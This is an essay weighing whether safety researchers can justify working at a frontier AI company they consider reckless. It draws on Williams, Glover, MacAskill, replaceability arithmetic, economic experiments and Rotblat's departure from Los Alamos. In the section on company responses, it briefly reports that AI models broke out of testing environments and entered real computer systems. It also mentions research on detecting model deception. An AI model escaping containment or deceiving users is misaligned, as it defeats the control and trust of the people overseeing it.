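# Can the good one does inside an ethically compromised AI company justify working there?

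## The question and what has to be weighed

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models of their time. Some employees think their company's conduct is dangerous or wrong but work there anyway because they expect to do more good inside than outside. Scientists in weapons laboratories made much the same argument long before AI. At AI companies, the argument usually concerns safety work, which aims to make AI models less likely to cause serious harm. Capabilities work, by contrast, mainly makes models more powerful.

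Suppose a researcher at an AI company builds tests that catch models deceiving their users. She thinks her employer is racing recklessly towards systems that nobody knows how to control. She also thinks her tests make a disaster somewhat less likely, and that she could not build them as well elsewhere, since the company has the newest models and the computing power to study them. Is she right to stay?

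She is invented, but people in her position exist. When a colleague resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, key staff still at the company publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

The critics' gravest objection is that these companies could cause a catastrophe. The leading companies want to build AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, accepts that one of them could build a system that causes an existential catastrophe, meaning one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its future. Competition makes this worse. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that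 Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned, said OpenAI and Anthropic care more about beating each other and their foreign rivals than about safety. Critics also complain of broken promises. Anthropic once pledged to halt development if it could not control the risks of its models, but has since removed the pledge (*'They're playing with our lives'*, The Straits Times, 2026). Critics also object to military contracts, which have set off protests among Google's own staff.

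OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not deny the danger. Anthropic's founders reasoned that the world would be better off if the people developing AI understood its risks and would make sacrifices to avoid them. Zarkesh (2026), who quit the company, still calls this premise sincere in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*. OpenAI has argued that releasing models as they improve gives society time to adapt. Huamani reports that both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring, after their models broke out of testing environments in the summer of 2026 and got into real computer systems. Industry leaders have also called for a coordinated slowdown, so that no company would have to stop alone. The usual answer to objections about military work is that democracies need good AI for their defence.

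Zarkesh worries that Anthropic's premise intensifies the race. If a company's staff believe that it will do more good than its competitors, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead and can more easily justify compromises on safety. This is one former employee's account, but Zarkesh joined because of the premise and still thinks well of the people who hold it.

### Four questions

Arguments about the researcher's job often mix up four questions: whether the company does net harm, whether her own work there does net harm, whether the job is permissible, and whether it is the best one open to her.

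Whether the company does net harm depends on a comparison with a world without it, which nobody can observe. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, explained his move partly by imagining the AI industry without Anthropic, which he felt worse about. He judged the company a net good in expectation, but said he was less sure of this than he would like to be. Zarkesh, who had worked there for almost two years, left in part after losing confidence in the same judgement. It is hard to see what evidence would settle their disagreement.

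A harmful company can contain useful jobs, so the researcher's own work has to be judged separately. 80,000 Hours thinks that most jobs at frontier companies, including those in sales, fundraising and human resources, mainly speed up the arrival of very powerful AI. But it makes an exception for work aimed directly at the risks. Protecting a powerful model from theft, for instance, is probably worthwhile however irresponsible the company is, whereas the value of a communications job depends heavily on whether the company deserves its good press. Carlsmith likewise says that Anthropic's overall effect does not decide whether he should work there, so long as his own presence does good.

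Work that does more good than harm might still be wrong. 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* has a separate category for jobs that have a positive net impact but break a moral rule, such as the rule against harming innocent people. A job that is acceptable on every other count may also be worse than another job the researcher could take, perhaps testing models for a government institute or a non-profit organisation.

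Treating these questions as one leads to hasty conclusions. It may be right for her to stay even if her employer is reckless, and she may have a better way to spend her working life even if her tests reduce risk.

Joining and staying can also call for different answers, even for the same person in the same job. An applicant compares herself with the candidate who would be hired instead. After three years she knows the systems, colleagues consult her, and the company could not replace her quickly, so she probably does more good, or more harm, than a newcomer would. She has also grown used to the pay, which usually includes equity (shares or options earned over time). 80,000 Hours observes that some people stay longer than they think they should because of such rewards. Her colleagues may have changed her mind too, through good arguments or simply through daily contact.

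The company's policy may also change after someone joins, and joining under an early policy doesn't mean agreeing to a later one. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then meant to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to think it desirable to push ahead.

### The sum

A rough sum puts the effects of the job in order. Let *G* be the good she does from within, *H* the harm her work does, *R* the harm a replacement would do in her place, and *L* the harm that follows from the legitimacy she lends. The net value of the job is then

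*V = G − (H − R) − L*

and she compares it with *A*, the net value of her best alternative.

The good done from within, *G*, is whatever goes better because she holds the post instead of the next candidate, such as better research, a safer decision or a warning that somebody heeds. Economists and charities call this difference counterfactual impact. *G* can also include money she gives away or skills she uses later. People disagree sharply about how large *G* is for a safety researcher. 80,000 Hours stresses that insiders have stronger models, more computing power and more information. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises against working at a frontier AI lab. It argues that no company has a workable way to align AI smarter than people, which means making such AI reliably pursue what people intend. It adds that one more researcher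 would not improve the odds much, and that a confidentiality agreement might keep her best insights inside the company. This argument shows that *G* may be a small change in probability, but even a slight reduction in the chance of human extinction would be worth a great deal. It also shows how little room for error she has, because a slight increase in that chance would do just as much harm.

The extra harm, *H − R*, is the harm that would not have happened if somebody else had taken the post. Safety work can cause extra harm too. Engineers invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, partly to make models easier to control. But the technique also made models more useful, which arguably sped up the whole field. The question of how much a replacement would have done anyway is called the problem of replaceability, and 80,000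 Hours thinks it excuses less than people hope.

This part of the sum can even count in a person's favour. 80,000 Hours gives Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for Nazi Germany, as an extreme example of someone who was right to take a harmful job. He saved 1,200 of his Jewish workers, which belongs under *G*. He also deliberately ran production inefficiently, so the army probably got less ammunition than it would have under an ordinary manager.

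Legitimacy is the trust and acceptance an organisation has, and it comes partly from the people who work there. A respected safety researcher on the staff may reassure customers, regulators and job applicants more than the company's conduct warrants. Carlsmith published a long account of his disagreements with Anthropic so that readers would not take his move there for a full endorsement. Taking an ethically doubtful job also makes it more acceptable for others to do so, and many of them will have no plan to use the position for good. *L* is probably the hardest quantity in the sum to estimate, but a well-known person adds more to it than a junior engineer does.

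She should assess her best alternative in the same way. For a job at a government institute, that means weighing the good and harm she would do there against what someone else would do in her place, rather than judging the job by its title.

If *V* is above zero, she does more good than harm by working there. If *V* is above *A*, the job is her best option, judged only by its effects. The company's overall record changes the size of the terms in the formula, and sometimes their sign, though it is not itself a term. For example, speeding up a company that makes the world safer may be a benefit, and trust in a company that deserves it does no harm.

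### Limits on what one may take part in

A consequentialist holds that only the effects of an action make it right or wrong. On this view, once a researcher has weighed every effect of each job she could take, she has no further moral question to answer. She should take the job with the best effects overall, and taking it is permissible because it is best.

Other moral theories weigh good against harm but do not let the total decide everything. Suppose a surgeon could kill one healthy person and use the organs to save five patients. Almost everybody thinks the surgeon may not do this, even though five lives outweigh one, because the victim has a right not to be killed. A milder view gives harm more weight than an equal benefit. The Petrie-Flom Center (2013), a health-law centre at Harvard, applied this view to people who take lucrative but harmful jobs to give to charity, and compared them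 with someone who orders a bombing raid. It does not seem right to cause the deaths of 100 civilians to save 101 others, even if the deaths are only a foreseen side effect. By the same reasoning, a person should not enter a harmful trade when the good she would do only slightly exceeds the harm. Much then depends on how far she shares responsibility for a wrong that others mainly commit, which philosophers call complicity.

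Few philosophers treat such limits as absolute. 80,000 Hours's rough impression of the literature is that many people think causing harm becomes permissible when the benefits are about 100 times larger, while those closer to consequentialism might accept 10 times and stricter moralists might want more than 1,000. These figures are guesses about opinion, and nobody has measured a threshold. When the benefits fall below the threshold, 80,000 Hours considers whether the harm is a means to the good or a side effect, whether the people harmed consent, and whether the arrangement is exploitative or unjust.

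The researcher does well on some of these criteria and badly on the rest. If her tests help the company release stronger models sooner, that is a side effect her plan does not depend on. But an AI catastrophe would harm nearly everyone, and hardly anyone has agreed to the risk. Under the guide's procedure, lack of consent is enough to make a harmful job doubtful unless the benefits are enormous. One might reply that people living near a chemical plant or a busy road never agreed to the risk either, and that it would be odd to condemn everyone who works in chemicals or transport. This reply has some force, but less where the possible harm is extinction and no public authority has approved the risk.

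Consequentialists also have reasons to distrust a calculation that weighs a job's benefits against its harms. Someone who compares careers using rough guesses will tend to choose one whose benefits she has overestimated, because the overestimate raised its ranking. The risk is greater when the career also brings her money and status. She may also doubt that consequentialism is true. In a survey of 931 professional philosophers that the charity 80,000 Hours cites, about 24% accepted or leaned towards it, and about 26% towards deontology, the family of views built on duties and rights. For these reasons, the charity advises against careers that directly cause serious harm, even for the sake of a greater good. It still recommends some jobs at frontier AI companies because it thinks the work itself reduces the danger from AI.

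### Exit and voice

So far the researcher either holds the job or does not, but she could also try to change the company. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving a disappointing organisation "exit", and complaining, arguing or protesting in the hope that its leaders will change course "voice". His third response was loyalty, but Adelman, in *Listen Closely*, an essay for the book's fiftieth anniversary, considers it the weakest part of the scheme and closer to a default than a choice.

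Exit and voice affect each other, and voice is stronger when exit is a credible threat. Hirschman drew on James Steuart, an eighteenth-century Scottish economist, who observed that kings learned to listen to bankers' complaints once bankers could move their money between countries. A king who failed to honour his debts now risked losing the bankers' fortunes altogether.

Similarly, if the researcher's managers know that she cannot realistically leave, they can listen to her objections and carry on as before. 80,000 Hours advises people at AI companies to keep savings, friends and intellectual influences outside the firm, so that they could quit if they had to. The advice is mainly meant to protect their judgement, but on Hirschman's reasoning, being able to quit should also make managers take their objections more seriously.

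People who cannot easily leave an organisation can still have power within it. Schoppa argues in *Taking Voice Seriously* that limited exit can lead people to speak up and organise, because they have nowhere better to go. AI researchers can leave easily because rival companies are eager to hire them, but a researcher who objects to the AI race gains little by joining another company in it. She may therefore have more reason to stay and organise than her job prospects would suggest.

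But objecting from inside often fails. Adelman complains that big organisations pretend to listen and wait for the outcry to pass. 80,000 Hours expects that many internal complaints at AI companies will make no difference or even backfire, and it advises applicants not to make the hope of changing a company's culture a big reason for taking a job.

People can also sometimes speak out effectively after they leave. James Mattis resigned as US defence secretary in late 2018 after deep disagreements with President Trump, then kept quiet for about a year and a half. In June 2020 he publicly condemned the use of force against peaceful protesters, and Adelman credits him with spurring many other establishment figures to speak out. People listened because of the office he had held. A researcher who is thinking of leaving should therefore consider what she could say from outside as part of the value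 of leaving, and check what her contract would forbid her to say.

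## The chemist offered a weapons job: integrity and replaceability

In 1973 the British philosopher Bernard Williams published a critique of utilitarianism, the form of consequentialism on which people should produce as much well-being as they can. His example of George has become the standard case of a good person with a bad job offer. George has just taken a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His poor health rules out some posts, his wife has to work, and the strain is damaging their small children. As the University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, "Against Utilitarianism"* retells the story, an older chemist says he can get George a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George answers that he opposes chemical warfare and cannot accept. The older man is not keen on it either, but points out that the laboratory will carry on without George. If George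 refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research with far greater zeal.

For a utilitarian, George should clearly take the job. His family gets an income, and the weapons arrive more slowly because a reluctant chemist is doing the work. In the formula for a job's net value, *H* (George's harm) is smaller than *R* (his replacement's), so he prevents some harm by taking the job. His own misery counts against taking it, but no more than anybody else's would. Williams thought that George still had a strong reason to refuse, and that utilitarians could not explain that reason.

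### What the sum leaves out

Part of Williams's complaint is that utilitarians hold people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, a doctrine he called negative responsibility. On this view, if George turns the job down and the zealous chemist who takes it invents a deadlier gas, George has to answer for the difference, even though the other chemist can decide for himself. According to Pomona College's lecture notes *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), Williams thought this made people responsible for too much, including what other people do.

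Williams put more emphasis on integrity. He meant something close to wholeness, the fit between a person's actions and the commitments she has built her life around. George's opposition to chemical weapons is one of these commitments. A utilitarian has to treat it as one preference among many, which George must set aside whenever doing so would have better consequences overall. Whether it would depends largely on what other people happen to be doing, such as whether a zealous chemist is looking for work. Williams doubted that anyone could be truly committed to something on those terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* describes much of his work as an attempt to see how moral theory can avoid alienating people from their deepest values.

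Williams did not think that integrity always outweighs the consequences. In a companion example, a traveller called Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. If Jim shoots one captive himself, the soldiers will free the rest. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot. But he added that this is "not to be found out just by asking the utilitarian's questions", a line the philosopher William MacAskill (2013) quotes in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*.

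Jim acts once to save people standing in front of him, while George would spend years on weapons research for the sake of people he will never identify. A researcher who joins an AI company is like George in both respects. But if she builds tests to detect when models deceive their users, her daily work serves the commitment that made her worry about the company. George's work would go against his commitment, and most of the good he did would come from doing the work badly. So the objection from integrity is much stronger against someone who takes a capabilities job to slow capabilities work down than against someone who builds these tests.

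Consequentialists usually reply that George is keeping his hands clean while other people suffer for it. Jonathan Glover, another British philosopher, developed this reply in "It makes no difference whether or not I do it" (1975; Polish translation, Glover, 2003). He started from the Nobel lecture of the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said that a brave person lets the lie come into the world, and even rule it, but not through him. Someone who follows this "Solzhenitsyn principle" can agree that chemical weapons are bad because of what they do to people, and still refuse to make them. Glover objected that the refusal will probably harm others. He compared such a person to an old woman in *The Brothers Karamazov* whom an angel is pulling out of a lake of fire by an onion she once gave to a beggar. When other sinners catch hold of her, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion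 is hers, and it breaks and she falls back in.

Glover also thought that people confuse judging an act with judging the person who does it. If Jim refused to shoot and explained that he could not bring himself to do it, he would be showing a fine trait that had too strong an influence on him. Glover had less sympathy for a Jim who explained that he had read an interesting article by Bernard Williams and was letting nineteen people he could have saved die to preserve his integrity.

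Williams anticipated the charge of squeamishness and answered it in Jim's case. He argued that it persuades only someone who already sees the situation as a utilitarian. Anyone else in Jim's place would experience his reluctance to shoot as an expression of the thought that shooting is wrong, not merely as an unpleasant feeling. George could say the same of his reluctance to work on weapons. Glover replied that people often overrule such feelings without losing their sense of who they are. Someone may recoil from experiments on animals and then, after thinking about medical research, decide that the first reaction was exaggerated. An atheist with a strict upbringing may feel guilty for staying in bed on Sunday. These examples give George a good reason to examine his conviction, but not to abandon it if he still holds it afterward.

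MacAskill accepts for the sake of argument that Williams is right about George, but denies that many real people are like George. Some have no deep commitment against the industry, and others have one that rests on a mistake. A climate campaigner may loathe oil companies because their staff usually make climate change worse, but she should drop that loathing if a job at one would let her do more against climate change. MacAskill's example is Friedrich Engels, a communist who hated working in his family's capitalist firm but did it to pay for Karl Marx's research and printing. Most people would say Engels acted with great integrity.

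MacAskill's argument works only if the campaigner's commitment was to results. If George is committed to reducing the number of chemical weapons, the older chemist has shown him that he can do so by taking the job. If he is committed to having no part in making them, he is not mistaken to refuse, and the argument does not apply to him. Many people who worry about AI do seem to care mainly about results. They want to prevent a catastrophe and have no objection in principle to working with large models. They can appeal to integrity to justify either staying or leaving, so it matters whether their presence changes the result.

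### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

The clean-hands reply assumes that the older chemist is right and somebody worse will otherwise take the job. Most of Glover's paper is about how much this assumption can excuse. He began with a scientist who admits that his country would be better off without research on chemical and biological weapons, but who does the research because another scientist would take his place. People defended British arms sales to apartheid South Africa in the same way in the 1970s. Glover found the argument hard to fault if only consequences matter, but he also found it alarming, because there will always be somebody else willing to work as a hired killer or guard a gas chamber.

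Glover did not think it helps to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. He drew on the philosopher David Lyons, who had argued that the question must include every feature of the situation that affects the consequences. Suppose that biologists accepted weapons work whenever an equally qualified colleague would otherwise accept it. There would be about as much weapons research as if they had refused, so considering everyone's choices leads to the same conclusion as considering one person's, that accepting the work makes little difference to how much is done.

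Glover put more trust in side effects. A scientist who turns the job down can look for useful research to do instead, whereas the rival, if he doesn't get the job, may well spend his time on something useless. Refusing on principle also makes weapons research a little less respectable among colleagues, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against such research without looking like a hypocrite. A scientist who takes the job intending to work as slowly as he can without being dismissed has to deceive his employer every day. Glover thought this habit would be hard to confine to one part of a life, and that a man who disgusts himself may lose the self-respect he needs to act morally.

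Glover admitted that side effects will not always be enough to defeat the replaceability excuse. He imagined a scientist whose example nobody would follow, with a large family, little money and hardly any chance of other work. George's situation is nearly the same. On Glover's account, the excuse sometimes succeeds, but less often than the people who use it suppose.

If everybody knew that the excuse is sometimes good, people would use it to rationalise terrible behaviour, as Pomona College (2021) explains in lecture notes on the paper. Glover accepted that a consequentialist might have to act on such reasoning in secret, and he saw no contradiction in that as long as the cases were few. Such secrecy is harder to maintain in an industry where people know one another and notice who works where.

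Glover distinguished the replacement excuse from the excuse that one person's share of a harm is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch. The next week, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes a single bean from each of the hundred bowls. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean. If harms too small to notice count as nothing, no bandit has done anything wrong, yet the villagers go hungry again. Glover concluded that each act counts for its fraction of the harm. An engineer whose work brings a dangerous model forward by an hour therefore cannot dismiss the hour as too small to count. She can still argue that someone else would have brought it forward by the same hour, which is a separate claim about what would have happened without her.

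MacAskill built career advice on claims of this kind. In his example, a graduate called Sophie could save ten lives a week by working for a charity. Charity jobs are competitive and her replacement would save nine, so by taking the job she saves only one extra life a week. He then applied the same reasoning to harm. Suppose Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company to give away much of her salary. If she turned the job down, somebody else would take it, cause about as much carbon dioxide, and probably care less about it. Emissions hurt everyone slightly, and Sophie adds nothing to the total, so she makes nobody worse off while her donations make some people better off. MacAskill argues that even the people worst hit by climate change would ask her to take the job if they knew all this.

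MacAskill is more careful about a trader who speculates on wheat. She would make different trades from her replacement, so she would hurt some people who would otherwise have escaped, even if the total harm stayed the same. He thinks she may still be justified if the harm is an unintended side effect, and if she either reduces the total or does far more good with her earnings. The danger from AI is more like that from carbon dioxide than from wheat speculation, because a catastrophe would threaten nearly everyone. A researcher who really did lower its probability would improve the prospects of the same people who never agreed to the risk. This somewhat weakens the objection from consent, provided that her estimate is right.

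MacAskill's critics doubt his calculations. A blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre quotes Allen, who says he spent more than three decades on Wall Street. He asked how much everyone in the mortgage securitisation industry would have to give to charity to undo the harm they had caused, and answered, "More than they have ever made." MacAskill could fairly reply that this is the harm done by the whole industry, and that one banker's refusal would have prevented very little of it. But if every banker reasons this way, the industry will always have enough bankers to continue.

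Replaceability also cannot be used to decide which jobs are too bad to take. MacAskill does not defend becoming a hit man or a concentration camp guard, because he thinks the moral reasons against such jobs are much stronger. But a camp guard is as easy to replace as an oil engineer, so those reasons, rather than replaceability, rule out the guard's job. He also has to assume that people compete for the harmful job, while holding that such jobs pay more because fewer people want them. Both can be true, since high pay attracts applicants, but an employer who has to pay extra to fill a post still loses something when a good candidate refuses.

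### Putting numbers on a replacement

An invented example makes the reasoning easier to check. Suppose a job does 100 units of harm when George does it. If he refuses, there is a probability *p* that someone else fills the post, and that person would do *R* units of harm. The harm George adds by accepting is then

*100 − p × R*

| Chance that someone else fills the post | Harm the replacement would do | Harm George adds by accepting |
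|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90 | 10 |
| 60% | 90 | 46 |
| 100% | 120 | −20 |
| 60% | 120 | 28 |

If George would do 100 units of harm in the job, and a replacement who would do 90 is certain to take it if he refuses, George adds only 10. If there is only a 60% chance that the laboratory would fill the post with that replacement, the expected harm without George is 54 units, so he adds 46. In the case Williams described, a zealot is certain to take the job if George refuses. If the zealot would do 120 units of harm, George prevents 20 by accepting.

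The last row combines the zealot with the doubtful vacancy, and George adds 28. A worse rival justifies taking the job only if the rival is likely enough to get it otherwise. Here that probability has to exceed 100/120, or about 83%. The older chemist speaks as if he were certain the rival would be hired, but anyone who hears this argument in real life should ask how the person making it knows that.

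Even the third row may overstate how much harm George prevents. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, a thesis on replaceability, points out that one replacement sets off a chain of others. If George takes the job, the zealot goes somewhere else. Suppose the zealot joins another weapons laboratory and does 15 units more harm there than the person he displaces. George has then prevented 5 units of harm, not 20. If the zealot does 25 units more, George has increased the total harm by 5. The chain may also work in George's favour, for instance if the zealot leaves weapons research for a job at a paint company. George cannot trace the chain very far, and the longer it is, the less confident he can be in a figure like 20.

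### Hiring at an AI company

At an AI company, the answer depends on the post. If many well-qualified people apply for a junior engineering job, the first row is probably close. But if the company hires everyone who meets its standard, no other candidate is waiting, and a refusal leaves it one person short, at least for a while. For such a post, even 60% may be too high.

Rival companies are eager to hire AI researchers, which suggests that people who can do the work are scarce. A company would be unlikely to bid for a particular person if it expected the next candidate to be just as good. But this evidence is indirect and doesn't give a percentage. Outsiders rarely learn how long a post stayed empty after someone refused it, or whether the company dropped the project or gave it to existing staff. A candidate can at least ask the company what it would do if it couldn't hire her, as 80,000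 Hours' *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) recommends.

That article corrects the impression left by the charity's own earlier advice. It argues that someone who fits a job well is probably not especially replaceable, because employers try to choose the best applicant and, if they choose well, that person is better than the next in line. The article is about careers in general and mainly warns people against concluding that they would do little good, but its reasoning also applies to harmful work. A gifted engineer in a capabilities job speeds the company up more than her replacement would, so if the work is harmful, she also adds more to the harm.

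The point also makes George's situation look unusual. His replacement would do more harm only if his greater zeal outweighed any lack of skill, and an employer who wanted the weapons quickly would have picked that candidate over George. George gets the offer because a friend is helping him and, presumably, because the laboratory does not know how he feels about the work. An applicant who expects to slow down an AI company's work should wonder why the company would want to hire her.

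She has a better answer if her job is safety work. A company may sincerely want good tests for deception and hire her because she is the best person to build them. She and the company then want the same thing from her job, even if they disagree about nearly everything else. Her case rests far more on the good she does there, *G*, than on doing the company's harmful work more slowly than someone else would.

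But *G*, too, includes only the good that the next candidate would not have done. Sometimes anyone could do the harmful part of the job but nobody else could do the useful part. Another engineer might, for example, make the model just as powerful and care far less about testing it. This is a tempting assumption, though, and if the next candidate is equally careful, both the harm and the good added by taking the job shrink towards zero. AI companies face the same question when they argue that a less careful rival would otherwise build the technology.

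### How people use the excuse

Economists have tested how people behave when someone else would cause the harm anyway. In the best-known early experiment, Armin Falk and Nora Szech's *Morals and Markets* (2013), participants could save the life of a mouse or take money, and they decided either alone or by trading in a market (design quoted in Improbable Research, *Experimentally kill a mouse in/for/because of the market*, 2013). When deciding alone, 45.9% would kill a mouse for €10, and 75.9% did so in a market (figures reported in Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, 2024).

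The experiment is weak evidence about replacement. A market differs from a private decision in several ways, and in this experiment traders also had repeated chances to make a deal, while people deciding alone chose once. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir replicated the main result, ran further treatments, and attributed the result to the repetition. Ziegler and colleagues found some effect of markets after allowing for repetition, so the dispute is open.

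A later experiment isolates the excuse much better. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2019; journal version 2020), Falk, Neuber and Szech recruited 252 people, mostly students. Of these, 124 decided alone whether to take €10 and have a mouse killed or take nothing and save it. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, without seeing one another's choices. Each person still got €10 for choosing death, but if even one of the eight chose it, all eight mice died. A participant who expected someone else in the group to choose death could conclude that refusing would not save any mice.

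Among those who decided alone, 46.0% chose to kill, against 58.6% in the groups. A gap of this size would arise by chance about one time in 25, so on its own the result is not overwhelming. The economists repeated the test with 481 new participants, who could take €10 or let €15 go to a charity for children with cancer. Alone, 39.7% took the money. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice cancelled everybody's donation, 58.3% did. A further version had people choose in turn, and once somebody had cancelled the donation, nearly everyone after that took the money too. (The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would all have died without the experiment, so it saved many of them. Participants learned this only afterwards.)

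Falk and colleagues explain the choice with a simple rule. Let *c* be what the deaths cost a participant morally, measured in multiples of the €10, and let *p* be her estimate of the chance that her choice decides the outcome. If she cares only about consequences, she takes the money when

*c ≤ 1/p*

Someone for whom the deaths carry a moral cost of €40 refuses the €10 when she decides alone. If she thinks she has only a 20% chance of deciding the outcome, she takes the €10, as she would for any moral cost up to €50, because 20% of €50 is €10. This rule has the same structure as the calculation for George, with the moral cost discounted by probability. As the rule predicts, participants who thought their choice was less likely to matter killed more often.

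The experiment suggests that participants used their powerlessness as an excuse less than the facts would have allowed, rather than exaggerating it. In the charity version, the chance that all seven other members of a group would give up the money was about 0.2%, judging by how often people did so, and participants greatly overestimated it. Another 87 people, who had nothing to gain from the excuse, made similar guesses on average. This result may not carry over to a career, where the stakes are far higher than €10 and the odds of replacement are much harder to estimate.

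In the mouse groups, 17.9% of those who were certain that their choice would change nothing still refused the money. These participants look like George. The consequentialists brought about a result that most of them disliked. The economists estimate that the average participant would have paid about €71 to avoid the deaths of eight mice, yet in every group all eight mice died, and nobody earned more than €10. Each person who took the money because others would take it was also one of those others to the rest of the group, and the mice would have lived if all eight people had refused.

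Bartling and Özdemir ran a series of experiments on whether the excuse is weaker where people agree that an act is wrong. The first version of their paper, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), reported that participants did not use the excuse where a social norm condemned the selfish act, and were more inclined to use it where no norm existed. The published version (2023) says more cautiously that the data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the effect.

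Ziegler and colleagues found that a norm against harmful trades may do little to prevent them. They set up markets of five buyers and five sellers, in which each trade cancelled a €1.50 donation to UNICEF for measles vaccine. A hundred people took part in each of three kinds of market. When each person could trade only one unit, the groups made 75.5% of the trades that purely selfish people would have made. With a limit of three units, the figure was 78.3%. It rose to 99% when people could trade as much as they liked, so that a trader who held back left the deal to someone else. Participants in all three markets still rated such trades, on average, as at best "somewhat socially inappropriate".

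Most traders contributed to this, not just a few selfish ones. In the unrestricted market, 83% of participants tried to make the least profitable trades, which cancelled €1.50 of vaccine for €0.20 shared between buyer and seller. Only 16% did so where each person could trade just one unit. Groups that the economists assembled from people with middling moral scruples still made 99.8% of the possible trades. In another test, with 200 participants, the economists told some traders that most people had been active at the same point in an earlier session, and told others that nobody had. Among those who had to make the first offer, 70% went ahead when told that most had been active and 44% when told that nobody had. Believing that others will trade therefore makes people more willing to trade themselves.

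Bartling and Özdemir's results are hard to reconcile with these. The norm against cancelling a donation may have been too mild to restrain anyone, or it may have stopped influencing participants as they watched one another trade. People in the AI industry disagree about whether capabilities work is wrong, so even on Bartling and Özdemir's account, little would stop them from using the excuse.

The experiments show that people act on the replacement excuse, and that it can sway people who disapprove of what they are doing, but they don't show whether the excuse is a good one. The experimenters made replacement a rule of the game or let it follow from the other players' choices, so they could count how often it happened. George has only the older chemist's word that someone else would take the job. Even when replacement is certain, someone still has to judge whether making no difference removes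 the blame, and counting how many participants act on the excuse can't settle that. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped hide the losses of the energy company Enron, said that if he had objected, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it." Falk and colleagues quote him as an example of the replacement excuse, but he denies that being replaceable excuses him. It would also be a mistake to dismiss the excuse because people use it when they want the money, since it may still be true that their refusal would help nobody.

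Research on who takes such jobs gives more direct evidence of what a replacement would be like. In *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024) combined surveys, laboratory experiments and administrative data. They found that work people regard as immoral pays more, and that those who mind acting immorally the least are more likely to end up in it. In the study's public registration, Brun and colleagues note that this may be bad for society, since it puts the least scrupulous people in jobs where they can do harm. The finding also lends some support to George's older friend, because if scrupulous chemists avoid weapons laboratories, the next candidate is probably less scrupulous than George.

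An earlier version of the study, *Sorting and Wage Premiums in Immoral Work* (2020), traces the pattern to people's desire not to be involved in immoral work. That desire is close to the Solzhenitsyn principle, and it seems to be common enough to affect wages. An AI company that many researchers thought immoral might therefore have to pay higher wages, and each refusal would raise them slightly. But refusals would also leave the company with people who worry less about what they are building. A researcher with an offer from such a company has to judge which effect is larger in her case, and she will know more about her likely replacement if she has met others who do that kind of work.

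## Los Alamos: the physicist who left and those who stayed

George had only the older chemist's word for what another man would do in his place, but Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, could hope to check his reason for accepting weapons work. He feared that Nazi Germany was building an atomic bomb. When he learned late in 1944 that it was not, he left. He explains the decision in his essay "Leaving the Bomb Project" (1985), excerpted in *Rotblat Account*.

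In February 1939, Rotblat saw from his experiments in Poland that splitting uranium atoms might set off an enormous explosion. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he recalls trying to put the idea out of his mind because he thought scientists had no business making weapons of mass destruction. But he kept worrying that German scientists would have fewer scruples. That summer he consulted his mentor in Warsaw, Ludwik Wertenstein, who said only that he would not join such a project himself (Braun, Hinde and colleagues, *Joseph Rotblat*, 2007). Rotblat then went back to his post in Liverpool without his wife, who was too ill to travel. Germany invaded Poland a few days later, and she died in a Nazi concentration camp. By the end of the year he was running experiments to test whether a bomb could work.

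Rotblat told himself that the Allies needed the bomb so that nobody would use one. If Hitler had it too, only the threat of retaliation would deter him. Rotblat later called this reasoning folly, in a passage that Miller (2005) quotes in *Leaving the Manhatten Project*. He thought Hitler's last order from the Berlin bunker would probably have been to destroy London, whatever happened to Germany afterwards. So he came to think the argument had been weak even when he had grounds to fear a German bomb.

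Rotblat reached Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where the United States designed the bomb, early in 1944. In March he heard General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, because thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day in the war against Germany, but he stayed until December. He told the National Security Archive that he had realised on arrival that the bomb required a vast effort, which Germany was unlikely to manage, and that his presence was "not really justified". But he could not be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut.

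That was a fair reason for a while, since even a small chance of a Nazi bomb was worth guarding against. But nothing Rotblat could observe in New Mexico would have ruled out a German shortcut. The evidence came from Alsos, an American intelligence mission that entered Strasbourg in late 1944 and found signs that Germany had no large-scale bomb project. According to an obituary note in The New York Review of Books, Groves presumably told James Chadwick, the head of the British team, who told Rotblat.

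When Rotblat asked to leave, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick file of allegations that he planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat could show that the agents had invented conversations, and the chief conceded that the file was worthless but still forbade him to tell anybody why he was leaving. They agreed on the cover story that Rotblat was worried about his wife, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

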